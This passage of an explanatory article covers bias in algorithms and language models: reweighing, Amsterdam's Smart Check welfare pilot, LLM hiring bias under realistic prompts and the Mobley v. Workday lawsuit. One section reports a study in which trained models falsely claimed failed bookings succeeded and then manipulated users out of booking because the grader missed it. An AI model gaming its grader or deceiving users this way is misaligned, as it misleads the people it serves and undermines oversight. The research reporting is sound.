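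Both sides could be right, because a constant delay can look like a growing gap. Todd thinks AI is about two years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. METR's original results showed the length of tasks AI can do doubling every four months, so two years is six doublings, or a factor of 64. Suppose AI can now do easily verified tasks that take a person 64 hours, and harder-to-verify tasks that take one hour. If both lengths keep doubling every four months, in a year they will be 512 hours and eight hours. The delay will still be two years and the ratio will still be 64, but the gap will have grown from 63 hours to 504.

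The disagreement is therefore about whether open-ended abilities are improving more slowly. If they doubled only every eight months, the ratio would grow eightfold in two years. Todd accepts that research judgement, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. Measuring the difference would require running the same open-ended tests on several generations of models, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat theirs regularly.

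None of these results suggests that training on mathematics makes a model worse at judgement. Todd argues that it helps, because skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. A model can improve at two things at once, so training on checkable answers seems mostly to neglect what nobody counts rather than damage it. Feeds can damage it, because they have a limited number of places at the top and each angry post pushes something else down.

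### Grading open-ended work

Developers can make open-ended work easier to count by writing down what good work looks like and having people or other models grade it. Williams and colleagues tried this as a safeguard against manipulation. They used a second model, GPT-4o mini, to remove harmful conversations before they entered the training data. It followed written principles in one version and rated harm from 1 to 5 in another.

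Grading often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the trained model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and started talking people out of booking instead. In one typical reply, it asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The grader caught obvious lies more easily than discouraging remarks, so training favoured the discouraging remarks.

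Some of Todd's evidence for progress depends on similar grades. One benchmark measures "research taste" by how little computing power a model's experiments need to reach a given result, which can be checked but covers only part of what researchers mean by taste. For creative writing, Todd cites a website where people compare texts by two models, and a newspaper quiz in which readers preferred AI-written passages to those of famous authors more than half the time. Both rely on quick choices between short texts, much like the user preferences that favoured the GPT-4o update before its release.

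The legal tasks and philosophical arguments are stronger evidence, because doing well on them takes more than briefly pleasing a reader. But a model that learns to match experts' scores for arguments will also learn the experts' blind spots, just as X-ray software can learn those of radiologists.

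## Which remedies work, and against which source of bias?

A remedy has to change the step where the bias enters, so a developer first has to find that step. Collecting more grades from the same experts, for example, won't remove their blind spots from a model, because the new grades will have the same gaps.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Fault | What can repair it | What leaves it in place |
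|---|---|---|
| A group has too few examples (representation bias) | More examples of that group, correctly labelled | A new label for the same people |
| The label misstates the facts for one group (label bias) | A label closer to what matters | More examples with the old label |
| Outcomes are known only for people somebody selected (selective labels) | Selecting some people at random | More people selected in the old way |
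| Behaviour doesn't show what people want | Asking them, or testing how firm their choices are | More records of the same behaviour |

The story of the two engineers illustrates the first two rows, and the hospital algorithm shows how much a new label can change.

Random selection costs money or causes inconvenience, but it provides information that no amount of ordinary data contains. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applicants a year. If it lends to 50 of them at random and 35 repay, it loses money on the other 15 but learns that about 70% of the people it refuses would repay, give or take 13 percentage points. It would learn nothing about those people from another 1,000 loans to applicants who met its usual standard.

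Random selection does not correct a bad label. A hospital that offered places in its care programme to random patients would learn more about their bills, but not about how ill they were.

Historical bias in the strict sense is missing from the table because the data is accurate. A developer can only have the model aim for something other than the pattern in the records. Some methods do this by changing how much weight each record gets.

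### How reweighing works

Ntoutsi and colleagues list several ways to balance a dataset before training. One changes the labels of people close to the line between acceptance and rejection. Another, which Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy proposed in 2009, keeps every label but gives each record a weight that depends on the person's group and outcome. This is called reweighing, and the weight is

P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome).

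The top of the fraction is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. In the earlier hiring example, managers hired 400 of 500 applicants from group A and 250 of 500 from group B. Each group makes up half of the applicants, and 65% of all applicants got a job.

| Group and outcome | Records | Weight | Records × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
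| A, hired | 400 | 0.5 × 0.65 / 0.40 = 0.81 | 325 |
| A, rejected | 100 | 0.5 × 0.35 / 0.10 = 1.75 | 175 |
| B, hired | 250 | 0.5 × 0.65 / 0.25 = 1.30 | 325 |
| B, rejected | 250 | 0.5 × 0.35 / 0.25 = 0.70 | 175 |

During training, a mistake about a rejected member of group A now counts 1.75 times as much as an ordinary mistake, and one about a rejected member of group B counts 0.7 times as much. Both groups have a weighted hiring rate of 65%. The postcode model, which predicted 0.77 for one postcode and 0.53 for the other, would now predict 0.65 for both.

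It works so well here because the managers' prejudice didn't depend on anything else in the file. Suppose instead that half of the Bs mention a community association on their résumés, and that managers hired 20% of those and 80% of the other Bs. Managers still hired the same number of Bs overall, so the weights don't change. But a model trained with the association as an input predicts a 32% chance of being hired for people who mention it and 74% for everyone else. The average gap between the groups falls only from 30 points to 21, even though all the applicants are equally qualified.

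Reweighing therefore rests on two assumptions. One is that the groups ought to have the same rate of good outcomes, which is a version of "we're all equal". The other is that the labels are a reasonably accurate guide to who is stronger within each group. The Bs whom managers wrongly rejected are still in the data as rejections, with less weight.

If the first assumption is false, reweighing adds an error. For example, if 80% of one group and 50% of another really would repay a loan, a model trained on the reweighed data would underestimate the first group's repayment rate and overestimate the second's, and some borrowers would get loans they can't repay.

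### Changing the objective or the results

A developer can also leave the data alone and add a penalty for unequal treatment to the training objective. Suppose the objective is

error rate + *λ* × gap between the groups' selection rates,

where *λ* is the importance of the gap. One model has an error rate of 10% and a gap of 20 points, and another has an error rate of 12% and a gap of 5 points. With *λ* = 0.1, the first scores 0.12 and the second 0.125, so training prefers the first. With *λ* = 0.5, they score 0.20 and 0.145, and it prefers the second. The mathematics doesn't supply a value for *λ*, so somebody has to choose it.

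The choice of which gap to close matters even more. Some methods that Ntoutsi and colleagues describe require similar error rates in each group instead of similar selection rates. These methods measure errors against the labels, so a model that copied the prejudiced managers perfectly would meet the requirement, with no errors in either group, while selecting 80% of one and 50% of the other.

The third option is to adjust the finished model's results, for example by accepting the top 65% of each group. This takes little work and no retraining, but the firm must know each applicant's group when it decides. The adjustment also keeps the model's ranking within each group, including any mistakes in it.

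Ntoutsi and colleagues warn that methods for balancing data rely on rules of thumb and have poorly controlled effects. Amsterdam ran into this problem in practice.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Governments have used many algorithms in welfare and employment services, but *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that few independent studies show how they behave in practice. Amsterdam is an exception because the city gave journalists its code and ran their tests on its own records. The main accounts, both from the same investigation, are Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

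In Amsterdam, caseworkers check welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began designing an algorithm called Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first check, hoping to investigate fewer people while finding more errors.

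The model scored people on 15 features, such as their assets and previous benefits, and anyone who scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that could stand in for them. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the case had deserved investigation. City staff admitted that this label was open to interpretation.

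The city tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
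| Share of applicants needing no investigation whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show a disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants, and the last shows one for Dutch applicants. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch cases and 47% of the Dutch ones deserved an investigation. When the rates differ this much, correcting one row will generally make another worse, as in the dispute over COMPAS. Amsterdam chose to correct the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

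By that measure, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. When the city checked its caseworkers in the same way, it found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

Bias reversal could explain this if caseworkers had investigated Dutch people on weaker grounds than others, but nobody has shown that they did. Investigators may also have judged non-Dutch cases more harshly, which would be label bias.

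The city corrected the model by reweighing. Cases that deserved an investigation got more weight if the person had a Western nationality and less if not, and the other cases got the reverse. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. The city did not try to correct other gaps. The gap between parents and other applicants, which it hadn't examined, grew. So did the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often a flag was wrong.

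The city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, that the new model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and judged applications better than staff did. In 2022, a council of 15 welfare recipients and advocates had asked the city to stop the experiment, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that it was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could still hide unfair treatment of migrant women.

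In mid-2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding cases that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than other applicants.

Lighthouse Reports explains that the extra investigations happened because the cut-off suited the training data but was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved an investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of extra investigations. The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain.

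Some of the gap may be due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean it wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, with the same 22% difference, chance would be a much less likely explanation.

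The accounts also disagree about the comparison with caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the old process during the pilot, which would mean the city could compare the model's results only with those from earlier periods.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed such bias. Members of the project team had wanted about another year to improve it. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

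Reweighing did what it was designed to do on the data the city used to test it. But the training data covered only people whom caseworkers had already chosen to investigate, and new weights can't supply information about everyone else. Checking applications at random would have supplied it, but if 7% of applicants deserve an investigation, finding as many such cases as the training data contained would take about 24,000 checks, almost all of them on people who had done nothing wrong.

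Ending the pilot also meant returning to caseworkers, whose decisions the city had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", with biases of its own. The city has promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

### Testing whether a choice reflects a wish

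Feeds need a different kind of remedy, because clicks may be accurate records of what people did and still not show what they wanted. Ludwig and colleagues write the error in a person's choice as

*ε* = *D* − *D*\*,

where *D* is what the person chose and *D*\* is what they would have chosen after considering all the information available. Ordinary recommender systems assume that *ε* averages zero among similar people facing similar choices. If everybody clicks on angry posts too readily, that assumption is wrong.

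A study of New York court summonses shows that behaviour can be a misleading guide to people's intentions. 47% of people who received a summons for a minor offence missed their court date. When researchers redesigned the form to make the time and place easy to find, the figure fell by 7 percentage points. A risk score trained on missed appearances would have treated people who were confused by the original form as unwilling to come.

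Ludwig and colleagues propose a similar test for algorithms, in which the company gives a small random sample of users extra information or other suggestions and sees whether they change their choices. People who have already chosen what they would want on reflection should change less. Suppose a short description of each video leads 30% of the sample to abandon an angry political clip but only 3% to abandon a cooking lesson. Clicks on the clip are then weaker evidence of what people want, and the feed could give them less weight.

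This proposal would have its own problems, because the company chooses the extra information and could use it to steer people. A company may also be unwilling to act fully on what users tell it, as Facebook was when it weakened its survey-based ranking.

### Do instructions to a language model hold up?

An employer who screens applicants with a language model can't retrain it on better text, but can tell it not to discriminate. This worked well in early tests that changed only the name on a résumé. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, checked whether it also works when the instructions resemble a real employer's.

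Karvonen and Marks used 111 résumés for information technology jobs and changed the names to suggest different races and sexes. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. The models showed little bias in the simple version. In the realistic version, they added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

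With these details, models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash became biased despite the warnings, and differences in interview rates reached 12%. The bias always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Models that simply copied past hiring would be expected to do the opposite, so a check only for bias against Black candidates and women would have missed it.

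Removing names from résumés didn't eliminate the bias. Models also became biased when an anonymous résumé mentioned membership of an alumni group at Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, instead of one at Georgetown or Emory. When Karvonen and Marks asked the models to explain their reasoning, the explanations sounded neutral and didn't reveal the bias.

Karvonen and Marks instead change the numbers inside the model. A language model represents a résumé as long lists of numbers, and one direction in the space of those numbers may correspond roughly to race. They found this direction by averaging the numbers for texts about white people, doing the same for texts about Black people, and subtracting one average from the other. They then moved every résumé to the midpoint between the two averages along that direction, leaving everything unrelated to it the same. If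 the averages along that direction were 3 and 1, for example, every résumé would get a 2.

This method reduced the bias to below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%. It also worked for the college affiliations, although the direction came from a separate set of artificial texts. On a general knowledge test, two of the models lost less than half a percentage point, while the Gemma-3 models lost between 1 and 3.7 points. The method needs access to a model's internal numbers, which companies usually don't provide for their commercial models.

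It also corrects only the model's use of race when evaluating a résumé. If an applicant has less experience because earlier employers discriminated, the résumé still shows less experience.

Two papers also found that instructions are unreliable. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that neither asking a model to explain its reasoning nor adding a statement in favour of diversity consistently produced less bias than an ordinary prompt. Both worked best on suggested pay, where the models favoured men. *DeFrame* (2026) reports that instructions reduce bias on average, but that a model can seem fair when a question is worded one way and biased when it is worded another. Its method takes different wordings into account and gave more consistent answers, but it has to call the model several times per question. Most of the tests used fairly small models.

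### European rules on data

EU law long regulated discriminatory decisions more than the data behind them. Ntoutsi and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be accurate, but that this requirement doesn't prevent anyone from selecting an unrepresentative set of accurate data.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Under Article 10, developers must use training data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also examine it for likely biases and take steps to correct them. An amendment has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

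The hospital's cost data might have met Article 10's requirements on accuracy and coverage, since the bills were correct and included both Black and white patients. But Article 10 also requires developers to state what they assume the data measures. This addresses the problem of using a proxy, though a developer's assumptions could still be wrong.

A developer can't compare ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to them, and data protection law restricts the use of such information. Article 10 of the Act therefore allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and when other data, such as artificial records, won't do. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. Smart Check needed such data even though its model didn't use nationality, because the city couldn't discover the bias or calculate the weights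 without knowing people's nationalities.

### The American dispute over unintended discrimination

In the United States, the main dispute is whether a company should be liable for discrimination it didn't intend. Under disparate impact theory, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California says a plaintiff must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible, and show that it caused the disparity.

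In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order argues that this kind of liability treats unequal results as evidence of discrimination even when no one intended to discriminate, and pushes employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits. On this view, the law should protect individuals from unequal treatment, not guarantee similar results for groups. A company may also have no control over the causes of a gap, such as differences in schooling.

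Supporters reply that a rule about intent would miss much of what algorithms do. The firm that trained the postcode model never meant to harm group B and might not have known that it had. They can also point out that a plaintiff can't win by showing a gap alone, but has to link it to a specific practice. The two sides partly disagree about who should bear the burden of historical bias. If an accurate score disadvantages a group because of past injustice, disparate-impact law can require the employer to justify using it, while the order's approach leaves the applicants with the disadvantage.

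The order has changed enforcement but not the statutes. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination complaints, told its staff to close all investigations of disparate impact. A delivery driver whose case it had dropped sued the agency, but a judge dismissed the suit because the driver lacked standing. She could still sue her employer directly, as other workers can.

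### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent private case is against Workday, whose software employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and got none of them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the EEOC supported him early in the case and cited guidance on algorithms that the agency later deleted.

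No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. The table separates the claims from the rulings so far.

| What the plaintiffs allege | Workday's response | What the court has decided |
|---|---|---|
| The tools disadvantage Black applicants, women, people over 40 and disabled people | They assess qualifications, not protected characteristics | Nothing yet on whether this is true |
| Workday trains its AI on employers' existing staff, which can repeat old biases | It disputes this | Nothing yet on whether this is true |
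| Workday takes part in hiring decisions | Its customers decide whom to reject | The claim is plausible enough to proceed |
| Workday intended to discriminate | It denies wrongdoing | The judge rejected this claim |

In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a collective age claim. Workday then argued, as two federal appeals courts had held, that the age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact. The AARP Foundation, which represents older Americans, asked to file a brief opposing Workday, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026). In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that applicants can bring such claims (HR Dive, 2026).

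In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups, including groups defined by race and sex. They estimate that people submitted over 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). On 10 November, Workday opposed the request and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027.

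Workday told HR Dive that its tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That doesn't rule out bias, because other features can reveal the same facts. The plaintiffs point out that Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, which is one of the colleges in Karvonen and Marks's test. That test shows that software can infer race from a college. It doesn't show that Workday's tools did so or that this hurt Mobley, because it involved different models, and those models favoured Black candidates.

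Much of the dispute is now about missing data. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people in the collective. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features as from nearly 500 that hadn't. If that comparison is sound, it weakens the claim that the features caused the rejections. But most applicants for most jobs get rejected, so such reports could hide a sizeable difference in rejection rates between the two groups of employers.

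Workday has tested its tools for bias, but the plaintiffs can't see the results. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the results, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. She also found that Workday doesn't control its customers' applicant data, so it doesn't have to hand that data over. Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm that advises employers, recommend that other companies put their lawyers in charge of bias testing.
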